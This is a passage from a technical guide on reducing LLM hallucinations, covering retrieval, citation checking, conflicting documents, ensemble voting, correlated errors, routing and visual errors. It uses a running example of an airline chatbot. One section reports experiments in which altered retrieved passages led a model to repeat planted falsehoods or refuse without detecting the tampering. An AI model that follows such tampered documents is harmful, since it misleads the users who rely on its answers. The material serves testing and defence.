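On the research questions, Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. Without search, these two rates add up to more than 100%, because a claim with an invented source usually failed both checks. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source but weren't supported by it:

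| Research questions | Nonexistent or misidentified source | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most invented sources for both models, but nearly half of all GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still cited a real source that didn't support them. Readers may find these errors harder to catch than an invented title, because the link works and the paper is on the right topic.

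Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the models. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the search results. GPT also cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited more encyclopedic sources. So an operator who wants claims checked against particular papers should probably put the relevant text into the context rather than rely on the model to open a link.

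In a separate experiment of 350 short questions, models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think the real items leave a faint trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. If so, a system that searches only when the model declines to answer will miss many of the questions that need a search.

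### When earlier answers become context

On HalluHard's law, research and medical questions, models tended to hallucinate more in later turns. The input for each answer included the whole conversation so far, along with the model's own mistakes, and models sometimes cited the same wrong source again. On the research questions, between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2) of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later.

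Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their earlier errors. This is plausible, but for most models repeated citations seem too rare to explain the whole rise. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, repeated only 10 of its 256 wrong references. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, as conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

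An operator can reduce this risk by checking citations after each answer and removing any that fail from the history before the next turn. For a long conversation about several bookings, starting over with a short, checked summary may be safer than keeping every message.

### Distracting documents and long contexts

A longer context is more likely to contain the right passage, but it also contains more material that could mislead the model. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated the effect of length from that of similar content. They took 270 questions about 85 documents and supplied each question's source document alone, with two or four look-alikes, or with two or four random documents. The look-alikes covered the same topic but lacked the answer. The random documents were other questions' look-alikes, which kept the lengths comparable. The table shows the share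 of correct answers:

| Documents supplied | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 2 look-alikes | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and 4 look-alikes | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

gpt-5-mini's score fell by 5.6 points with four look-alike documents and by 1.5 points with four random ones. The difference between the two kinds of document was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four documents. The other models showed no consistent pattern, and gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with four look-alikes than with four random documents. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so some of the lost points may reflect excessive refusals rather than hallucination.

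These are modest losses for prompts that often ran to more than 80 pages. With models like these, adding a few extra documents is probably better than risking the loss of the right one. Removing the look-alikes would be better still, but that is hard to do by ranking. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) found that distracting passages could lead a model to a wrong answer even after software had moved the most relevant passages to the front.

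A model can also assess each passage before it is used to answer. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), assessment raised the share of useful evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three-quarters when the distractors came from other questions. Passages that contained a plausible wrong answer were harder to filter out, but assessment still improved the answers.

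All of this assumes that the context contains the right passage. Fasolino tested what happens when it doesn't, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model had instructions to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply that it lacked enough information. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

The same instruction also affected the model's results with retrieved passages. The model was right in 83.7% of runs when it had no documents and was allowed to use its own knowledge, but in 77.6% when it was given retrieved passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents, but said it didn't have enough information when given the passages.

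Retrieval looks better if wrong answers are counted separately from refusals. Without documents, the model never declined to answer and was wrong about 16% of the time. With retrieved passages, it declined 12.2% of the time and was wrong about 10% of the time. Retrieval therefore reduced both correct and false answers in this system. The experiment had only 37 distinct questions, all about well-known subjects, so the size of either effect could be quite different in another system.

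### When a document contradicts the model

Estimates of how often models follow a document over their stored knowledge vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several studies. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in the passage. In another, models followed fluent passages written to contradict them 96% of the time. In a third, models that received 50 to 100 passages gave memorized answers less than 3.6% of the time. The paper attributes these differences to the quality and amount of the evidence.

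The instructions matter too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked each model the same question in several ways to identify its own answer, then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to an asteroid impact, the plausible alternative was the gravity of Mars and the absurd one was a dance party.

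When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 got 89.2% of multiple-choice questions right if the passage it was given agreed with that knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% when the passage contradicted that knowledge plausibly and to 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. It was also unreliable when told to use only the passage, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge.

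These scores measure whether the model used the source it was told to use, not whether its answer was true, because Sun and colleagues took the plausible contradictions from questions with more than one acceptable answer. Still, they show that an operator can't enforce a rule for handling conflicts just by writing it into the prompt. Giving the model both passages isn't enough either. GPT-5.2 should then have reported both answers, but it scored only 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible.

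Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage made models rely on it about as much as adding an explanation did, or more. In the remaining errors, models tended to choose whichever answer appeared more often. If a search index holds five copies of an old fare rule and one of the new rule, a model may follow the old rule simply because it appears more often, so an operator should remove duplicates and expired documents before they reach the model.

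Augenstein reports that supplied text influenced models' answers least when the fact was one that changes over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the text's influence more strongly and consistently than how well known the fact was. This is a problem for retrieval, because changing facts such as fares are a main reason to use it.

A model that follows documents closely will also follow false ones. Fasolino altered retrieved passages, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, and looked at questions the model had answered correctly from the originals. With one altered passage, it no longer answered 35.7% of them correctly, and with three this rose to 72.0%. Many of these failures were refusals. With three altered passages, the model declined to answer 62.9% of the time and repeated a planted falsehood 15.2% of the time. In more than half of the answers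 that repeated a falsehood, the model also said the information was insufficient, so a refusal doesn't mean the model has detected the tampering.

### What extra context costs

The model has to process everything in its context. In MUDDLE, the prompts with two extra documents had a median length of about 85 pages. At an assumed 500 tokens per page and an invented price of $2 per million tokens, that is 42,500 tokens, or 8.5 cents, per question. Three passages of 200 tokens each would cost about a tenth of a cent.

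Conversation history adds up faster than it may seem, because the model usually receives all of it at every turn. If each turn adds $n$ tokens, then over $t$ turns the model processes

$$n + 2n + \cdots + tn = \frac{n\,t(t+1)}{2}$$

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the whole conversation is resent every time, ten turns use 55,000 tokens rather than 10,000. Some providers charge less for repeated text, but a long document inserted in the first turn can still be costly by the tenth.

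Searching also adds delay, and a second search adds more if its query depends on the results of the first. Assessing passages takes time too, but one assessment may be enough. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, averaging three quality judgments gave no reliable gain over a single one.

Automated citation checking is cheap compared with human labor. The search calls for HalluHard's judge cost about $0.11 for ten responses, plus the cost of running GPT-5-mini to read the results. In total, the judge cost about a third as much as one based on OpenAI's own web search and took about as long. The two students needed around ten hours to check the same ten responses.

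### Testing a retrieval system

A single accuracy score can't show whether a wrong answer came from the search or the model. To find out, the airline can take a set of questions with known answers and ask each one under four conditions:

| Documents supplied | Desired response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Decline, or give a correct answer from memory if the airline allows that | The model guesses |
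| The current rule | The right answer with a citation that supports it | The model misreads or overrides documents |
| The current rule and a similar one | The same answer | The system needs stricter selection |
| An altered rule that contradicts what the model says without documents | Whatever the conflict rule requires | The model doesn't follow the conflict rule |

The airline should also run the questions through its ordinary search. If the chatbot gets 95% right when given the current rule but only 80% right with its own search results, most of the problem is in retrieval, and a better model may not help much. The airline should also supply the similar rule alone. The chatbot should then decline to answer, since that rule doesn't contain the answer.

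To choose distracting documents, Luo and colleagues searched for texts on the same topic, had a model try to answer the question from each one's title and abstract, and discarded any that revealed the answer. A person then checked the rest. For contradictory documents, *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) took correct passages and replaced key names with others of the same type. The airline could swap deadlines and ticket classes in the same way.

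The tester must then check that each prompt contains what it should. In an earlier version of Fasolino's experiment, a rounding rule put an altered passage into every prompt that was supposed to have none. In the corrected version, a program meant to change numbers in all three passages did so only 6% of the time, because many passages had no suitable number. Logging the final text of each prompt would reveal both faults.

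Because the questions are the same in every condition, the tester can count how many answers changed from right to wrong, $b$, and from wrong to right, $c$. If the documents made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. With $n = b + c$ changes and $c$ the smaller count, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} \Big/ 2^n$$

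In Fasolino's faulty "unaltered" condition, 14 answers changed for the worse and one for the better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.001. When Fasolino compared two runs with truly identical prompts, one answer changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right, although the wording differed in about one run in nine. The airline should include a repeat run with identical prompts in its test to measure how much its chatbot's answers vary when the documents stay the same.

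The contradictory condition also needs careful grading, because an AI judge may rely on its stored knowledge instead of the passage. Sun and colleagues gave a model a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache and told it to answer from the passage. The model repeated the advice, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The airline's hand-labeled sample should therefore include some answers from this condition.

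## Combining several answers or several models

The airline's chatbot may give one customer the right refund deadline and another an invented one, even when both ask the same question and the model sees the same fare rules. The operator could ask the model five times and send the customer the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. It could also have several models vote, perhaps giving the better ones more weight. Two other options are routing, which sends each question to the one model that seems most likely to answer it correctly, and merging, in which a model writes a new answer from several drafts.

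Most of these methods use several times the compute of a single answer. They work only to the extent that the combined answers or models don't make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and three voters each have an 80% chance of being right, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

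For any odd number of voters $n$, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five independent voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. But if three voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right just 35.2% of the time, because voting favors the more likely answer even when it is wrong.

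Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, since the right answer only has to be the most common. If three voters are each right 40% of the time and never make the same mistake, exactly one of them is right in 43.2% of cases, which produces a three-way tie. Breaking these ties at random brings accuracy up to 49.6%.

As a vote grows, the result depends on whether the right answer is more likely than the most popular wrong one. In the Eastholm example, "lawyer" has a probability of 50% and "merchant" 30%, so "merchant" gets 37.5% of the votes that go to either. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the wrong answer's share the deceptiveness of a question. It proves that as the vote grows, accuracy approaches 100% if this share is below half and 0% if it is above half. If the mayor had been a merchant,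 the share would be 62.5%, and more samples would not help.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose five voters at 80% all share a single answer half the time and vote independently the other half. Their accuracy is then

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.942 = 0.871$$

More voters can raise the second term to 0.5 at most, so the total never exceeds 90%.

### When small models vote on hard questions

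In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Taking the majority vote instead of a single sample lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

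Both results are possible because a large vote makes the model's most likely answer nearly certain to win. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of two questions, where it prefers one particular wrong answer, and a 40% chance on a third, where its wrong answers are scattered. A single sample is right 27% of the time on average. A large vote almost always gets the first two questions wrong and the third right, for an average of about 33%. The vote therefore raises average accuracy while lowering accuracy on two of the three questions. On those two, users can no longer get the right answer by asking again.

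In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested even smaller models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They compared a vote among five sampled answers with the model's single answer at temperature 0. Voting changed right answers to wrong ones on 3% to 10.5% of the problems and wrong answers to right ones on 4% to 12.5%. Overall, it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the other.

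That loss is weak evidence of harm. Of the 200 answers, 14 changed for the worse and 8 for the better, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. The more useful finding is that in 80% to 90% of the cases where a right answer was lost, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. Requiring at least three votes would have prevented most of these losses, but it would also have discarded some of the gains.

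### Shared mistakes

Different models make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

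Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. Adding a model from a different company may therefore not provide an independent opinion. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the agreement between accurate models.

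Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same false claims. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

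When a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal values, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 across 15 open models. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When choosing a second model, accuracy probably matters more than family.

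Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared errors that needs no answer key. The airline could ask two models to judge "refunds are available after booking" and, separately, "refunds are not available after booking". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Averaging numerical answers runs into the same difficulty. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 rough-estimation questions to 15 open models. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied between answers. Averaging can remove only the varying part. The common part made up a median of 90.6% of the variance, so the number of independent answers that a team of 30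 is worth is

$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.906} = 1.1$$

Teams of 30 had a median of 1.7% less error than a single answer. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Letting the members debate didn't help much. After three rounds of seeing each other's answers and revising their own, the spread within teams shrank by 93%, but the error the members shared barely changed. Agreement after a debate is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between answers written separately.

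Context can also cause shared errors. If every call receives last year's fare rule, all five answers will probably repeat it, whichever models the airline uses.

### The co-failure ceiling

The co-failure rate, written $\beta$, is the share of questions that every member of an ensemble gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses it to set a limit on any method that returns one of its members' answers, including votes and routers. The proof takes one step: on a question where every member is wrong, whichever answer the method picks is wrong. Accuracy therefore can't exceed $1-\beta$. If the best single model has accuracy $a$, the largest possible gain is

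$$(1 - \beta) - a$$

Researchers more often report how strongly the errors of each pair of models are correlated. Chen proves that, with three or more models, this can't reveal the co-failure rate. A small example shows why. Models A, B and C each answer four questions on two different tests, and the table lists which of them fail:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
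| Test 1 | A | B | C | A, B and C |
| Test 2 | A and B | A and C | B and C | none |

On both tests, each model fails two questions and each pair fails together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model fails, is 25% on the first test and zero on the second. A lower co-failure rate raises the highest possible score, but a majority vote may still fall far below it. A vote would score 75% on the first test, the highest score possible there. On the second, it would score only 25%, while a perfect router would score 100%.

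Chen measured the co-failure rate, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model answered 83.6% correctly, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Choosing among the models' answers could therefore improve on the best model by at most 11.2 points. A statistical model fitted to the errors of every pair of models predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.3%.

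That prediction corresponds to about eight problems, roughly nine fewer than the 17 observed. The 95% interval for the measured rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few faulty reference answers could also produce such an excess, and 17 problems are few enough to check by hand. Still, Chen found higher rates than predicted on a harder mathematics set and on programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63.

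At least one model correctly answered each of 79 science questions when given answer options, but without the options, all the models failed on the same 10. In a large group, some model will usually guess the right option, so a multiple-choice test can make an ensemble look far more promising than it will be for a chatbot that writes its own answers.

### Routing questions to one model

A perfect router would reach the ceiling by picking a model with the right answer whenever the pool has one. Chen tried four real routers with a pool of 15 models on a mix of fairly easy tests. The best single model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%, so routing could add at most 4.4 points.

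A classifier trained on the wording of the questions achieved 9% of the possible gain over always using the best overall model, with an interval from −67% to 50%. Two stronger learned routers achieved −9% and −127%, so both did worse than always using that model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, received each question with a summary of every model's strengths. It sent every question to the best overall model, so it gained nothing.

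Chen's explanation is that a question's wording gives little indication of which strong model will fail on it. The experiment tested only one pool of models, and routing may do better when models have clear specialties, such as a particular language.

Routing can also save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes difficult questions to a more expensive one. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and used disagreement among the answers to decide when Claude Opus 4.8 should take over. On questions held back for testing, this was 11.4 points more accurate than dividing the same budget between the two models at random.

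### Mixed teams and weighted votes

Some teams of different models beat their best member. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) tested teams drawn from 15 open models on 11 sets of questions. Each team divided about 40 answers per question evenly among its members, and its vote was compared with a vote in which a single member supplied all the answers.

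Among 586 teams of strong, closely matched models, 92% beat the best member's own vote, by 1.33% on average. The average gain over the middle member was 3.70%, which may be the fairer comparison for an operator who doesn't know in advance which model will be best. The teams overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 586 independent teams would. Mixed teams also often cost less, since some of their answers came from cheaper models.

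Chen's results also support combining models of similar accuracy. In a group of six such models, three answers from different models beat three from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was about 2 points and could have been due to chance. Chen also tested all 455 possible trios from the pool of 15 models, without matching them for accuracy. Voting then scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on easier ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models on their estimation questions, and none was significantly better than the best single-model team.

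Unequal votes can go wrong even when errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two are right 60%, a simple majority is right 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one. With independent errors and two possible answers, the best weight for a model with accuracy $p$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives the strong model a weight of 2.20 and the weak ones 0.41 each, so the weak models can never outvote it, even together. The ensemble scores 90%, the same as the strong model alone, which takes a third as many calls.

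Weighting models by overall accuracy also doesn't help when a model that is usually weaker is the most accurate on an obscure topic. Till and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can be outvoted if several others make the same mistake.

Correlated errors also complicate the choice of which models to combine. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, but this approach can fail otherwise. On one medical question, a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% gave the wrong answer, while a group of models from four developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, gave the right one.

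They also calculate how low the error rate can go when infinitely many equally accurate models vote on a two-answer question. If each has accuracy $\alpha$, the correlation $\rho$ between any two models' underlying tendency to fail is the same, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the limit is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For models that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, the error rate of a majority vote levels off at 11.7% as more models are added, about double the 5.8% that five independent models would reach. The real limit may be higher, because this calculation uses the kind of statistical model that underestimated how often models fail together in Chen's data.

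### Agreement as a filter

Agreement between runs is often more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing an answer. Suppose a model always gets 70 questions out of 100 right, always gives the same wrong answers to another 10, and has an even chance on the remaining 20, which have two possible answers each. A single run scores 80% on average. A majority vote of three runs also averages 80%, because the vote still has an even chance of being right on those 20 questions. If the system answers only when all three runs agree, it answers 85 questions on average and gets 85.3% of them right. Requiring more runs to agree could raise this towards 87.5% but no higher, because every run repeats the same 10 errors.

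Mehta found much the same pattern in agents that searched a small collection of documents to answer questions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, then used the stored runs to simulate a vote of three and a filter that required all three to agree. The last column multiplies the filter's coverage by its error rate:

| Model | Right, one run | Right, vote of three | Right when all three agree | Coverage of the filter | Wrong, share of all questions, one run → filter |
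|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 26.4% → 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 18.5% → 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 20.4% → 6.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 27.8% → 17.2% |

Voting gained 0 to 2 points. For three of the four models, the filter gained 6 to 14 points at 54% to 62% coverage. Mehta attributes voting's poor results to early wrong steps, which commit an agent to a wrong path, so runs that take the same wrong step reach the same wrong answer. Some of the consistent errors were correct answers that the automatic scoring rejected, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul".

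The filter also removes right answers. GPT-5 would correctly answer 49% of all questions with the filter, compared with 80% without it. If declining neither helps nor harms, the filter is worthwhile for GPT-5 only when a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This ratio is 1.4 for Llama and 2.5 for Claude. The filter might suit a travel chatbot that can hand customers to a human agent, but it might not suit a search assistant.

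Agreement among three Gemini runs was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right, but how much the runs' steps varied was informative. Gemini was right on 86.5% of the questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41.2% of those where they followed four or more. It may therefore be worth comparing agents' actions across runs as well as their answers.

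An operator can also set the agreement threshold anywhere between a simple vote and unanimity. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had a small Llama model extract three findings from 500 heart surgery notes. Raising the threshold increased the share of given answers that were right from 70% to 93% for how badly one heart valve leaked, from 85% to 94% for how narrow it was, and from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity. Simple voting gained at most 4 points on each finding. They also prove that, under their mathematical model, a stricter threshold can never increase the number of questions answered correctly, so all of the improvement comes from withholding answers.

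Bahuguna's results show that agreement can also mislead. On the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, above its average but hardly reliable. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, below its average and below its score where the samples agreed least. Bahuguna offers no explanation. The questions were very hard for these models, so they may often have repeated the same errors across samples. Operators should check that agreement predicts accuracy on their own questions before relying on it.

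### Long answers and merged answers

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a date or the letter of an option, but two paragraph-long answers will almost never match word for word. Software can group answers by meaning, for instance by asking another model whether two are equivalent, but long answers may agree on nine points and differ on the tenth. If an answer makes ten claims and each has two plausible versions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, so five answers could all be different even if a clear majority agreed on each claim.

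For the airline, the simplest solution is probably to vote only on the details that matter, such as the deadline and the fee. The winning details must still belong to the same rule. If the deadline comes from two answers about one type of ticket and the fee from two answers about another, the system could produce a rule that no answer gave.

A merged answer isn't subject to Chen's ceiling, because it doesn't have to match any of the drafts. If one draft gets the deadline right but the form wrong, and another does the reverse, a model that combines them could get both right. It could also keep both errors or add a new one. Other systems, including some ensembles of vision-language models, merge earlier by averaging the models' probabilities for each token.

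Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, warn that a model summarizing several drafts can blend conflicting details. Their system, which Meta uses to interpret regulations, instead picks the existing draft that is most similar to all the others. The similarity of two drafts $c_i$ and $c_j$ is

$$U(c_i,c_j) = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity of meaning} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{overlap in wording}$$

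with $\alpha$ at about 0.6. If even the best draft is too unlike the others, the system declines to answer. Since it returns a member's answer, it is subject to the ceiling.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a model answering once at temperature 0 gave true and informative answers 69.5% of the time. Having a model choose the most consistent of eight drafts raised this to 76.5%, and choosing by similarity instead raised it to 80.3%. Choosing with the answer key would have given 81.5%, so choosing better among these drafts could not have fixed most of the remaining errors. Similarity can also miss contradictions, because "you can apply after booking" and "you cannot apply after booking" share nearly all their words.

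In Meta's workflow, legal experts compared the system's interpretations with ones written by lawyers. The system's interpretations contradicted the source text less often than the lawyers' did (2.5% of cases against 4.7%) but made uncited references twice as often (25.2% against 12.4%). Many of the system's uncited references were numbers the model had calculated from the text. Whether these are hallucinations depends on whether the standard counts a correct inference as support.

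Fang and colleagues also show how much assuming independence can understate the risk of accepting a falsehood. With four models, four drafts from each, a 10% error rate and a threshold of 70% agreement, they estimate the risk at about 1 in 100 million if all drafts are independent, but about 1 in 10,000 if drafts from the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The second estimate still assumes that different models err independently, so the true risk is probably higher.

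### Calls, delay and price

Three runs cost about three times as much as one. Mehta puts three agent runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, depending on the model. For GPT-5, the vote of three raised accuracy by half a percentage point and took two extra runs per question, or about 400 extra runs for each additional right answer. At the previous section's invented price of 8.5 cents for an 85-page prompt, a five-answer vote would cost 42.5 cents, unless the provider charges less for repeated text.

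A system that runs its calls at the same time waits only as long as the slowest one takes, but more calls make a slow one more likely. If each call independently has a 10% chance of taking more than ten seconds, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five calls and 81% with 16, the number Meta uses.

An operator can save calls by stopping a vote as soon as the result is certain. With two possible answers and five voters that are each right 80% of the time, stopping when one answer has three votes takes 3.6 calls on average. The result is the same as with all five, but the later calls can't begin until the earlier ones have finished.

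Another way to save is to hold a vote only when the first answer looks doubtful. If that happens on a share $q$ of questions and the first answer counts as one of $N$ votes, the average number of calls is

$$1 + (N-1)q$$

Taking five votes on 30% of questions and a single answer on the rest averages 2.2 calls per question instead of 5. Yang and colleagues used the model's token probabilities and features of the question to decide when to vote. Their method used 36% to 79% less computation than always voting and kept about 98% of its accuracy, though the estimates were uncertain enough that the share of accuracy kept could be below 80% in some settings.

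### A pilot test before paying for an ensemble

The airline can learn most of what it needs from a single batch of stored answers.

1. **Collect the answers.** Take 1,000 questions from the chat logs, check the correct answers by hand, and run three candidate models five times each with the same documents and settings as in production. At one cent per call, the 15,000 calls cost $150. Customers write their own questions and read free text, so the pilot shouldn't use multiple choice.
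2. **Calculate the largest possible gain.** Use the first 500 questions for this. Suppose the best model is right 90% of the time on a single run, and all 15 answers are wrong on 30 questions, or 6%. The most that any vote or router could gain on these questions is 4 points. To allow for chance, Chen uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the co-failure rate, which is about 4.4% here. Taking the 90% as given, the airline can be 95% confident that the gain won't exceed 5.6 points. If that wouldn't justify the extra cost, it can stop.
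3. **Read the questions that every model failed.** If the answer key is wrong, correct it. If the right fare rule was missing from the context, fix the retrieval system, since more voters won't supply the rule.
4. **Try the rules on the stored answers.** Simulate a vote of three, a vote of five, a mixed team and several agreement thresholds. This needs no new calls. For each threshold, record the coverage as well as the share of given answers that are wrong, and look for questions on which all the answers agree and are false.
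5. **Test one rule on the other 500 questions.** Compare it with the best single model and count the answers that changed. If a vote fixes 20 answers and breaks 10, the gain is 2 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. If the same pattern held over 1,000 test questions, with 40 fixed and 20 broken, that probability would be about 1.4%.
6. **Price the alternatives.** Compare the ensemble with a stronger single model that costs the same per question, and measure the delay with all the calls running at once. If only the agreement filter beats the single model, the airline also has to budget for the people who will answer the questions it withholds.

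## Adding images, and checking that the model uses them

Some of the airline's customers ask questions that neither the fare rules nor a vote over several answers can settle. One sends a photograph of a ticket and asks whether it is refundable. Another sends a picture of a suitcase with a missing wheel and asks about compensation. The pictures show the fare code and the damage, which the text does not include. But a model can misdescribe a picture, or describe one it never received.

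### Common errors in describing pictures

*Beyond Single Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides visual hallucinations into errors about objects, attributes and relations. Given the suitcase photograph, a model might mention a second suitcase that isn't there, call a blue case black, or describe a loose strap as attached to the handle. The paper also counts omitting an object as a hallucination, which the reference-world definition does not.

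*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by likely cause. In a co-occurrence error, the model reports an object that usually appears in such scenes but is missing from this one. In a similarity error, it mistakes one object for another that looks like it. In an uncertainty error, it answers a question that the picture can't settle, such as which city a street is in. The researchers tested for these errors with edited photographs, keeping 502 of 2,000 after manual checks.

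Larger models did only slightly better on all three types. Better language models made fewer co-occurrence errors, while stronger image encoders and higher resolution reduced similarity errors. If a system confuses similar objects, sending it sharper pictures may therefore help more than choosing a bigger model. Enlarging the photograph of the striped shoe helped in the same way.

Expectations learned from text can also override what a picture shows. Suppose a user photographs a green banana and asks what color it is. With invented numbers, the model might give "yellow" a probability of 90% without the photograph and 55% with it, while "green" rises from 9.9% to 43%. The photograph has made "green" more than four times as probable, but the model's most likely answer is still "yellow". Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, express the effect of an image $v$ on an answer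 $y$ to a question $x$ as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(y \mid v,x)}{P(y \mid x)} $$

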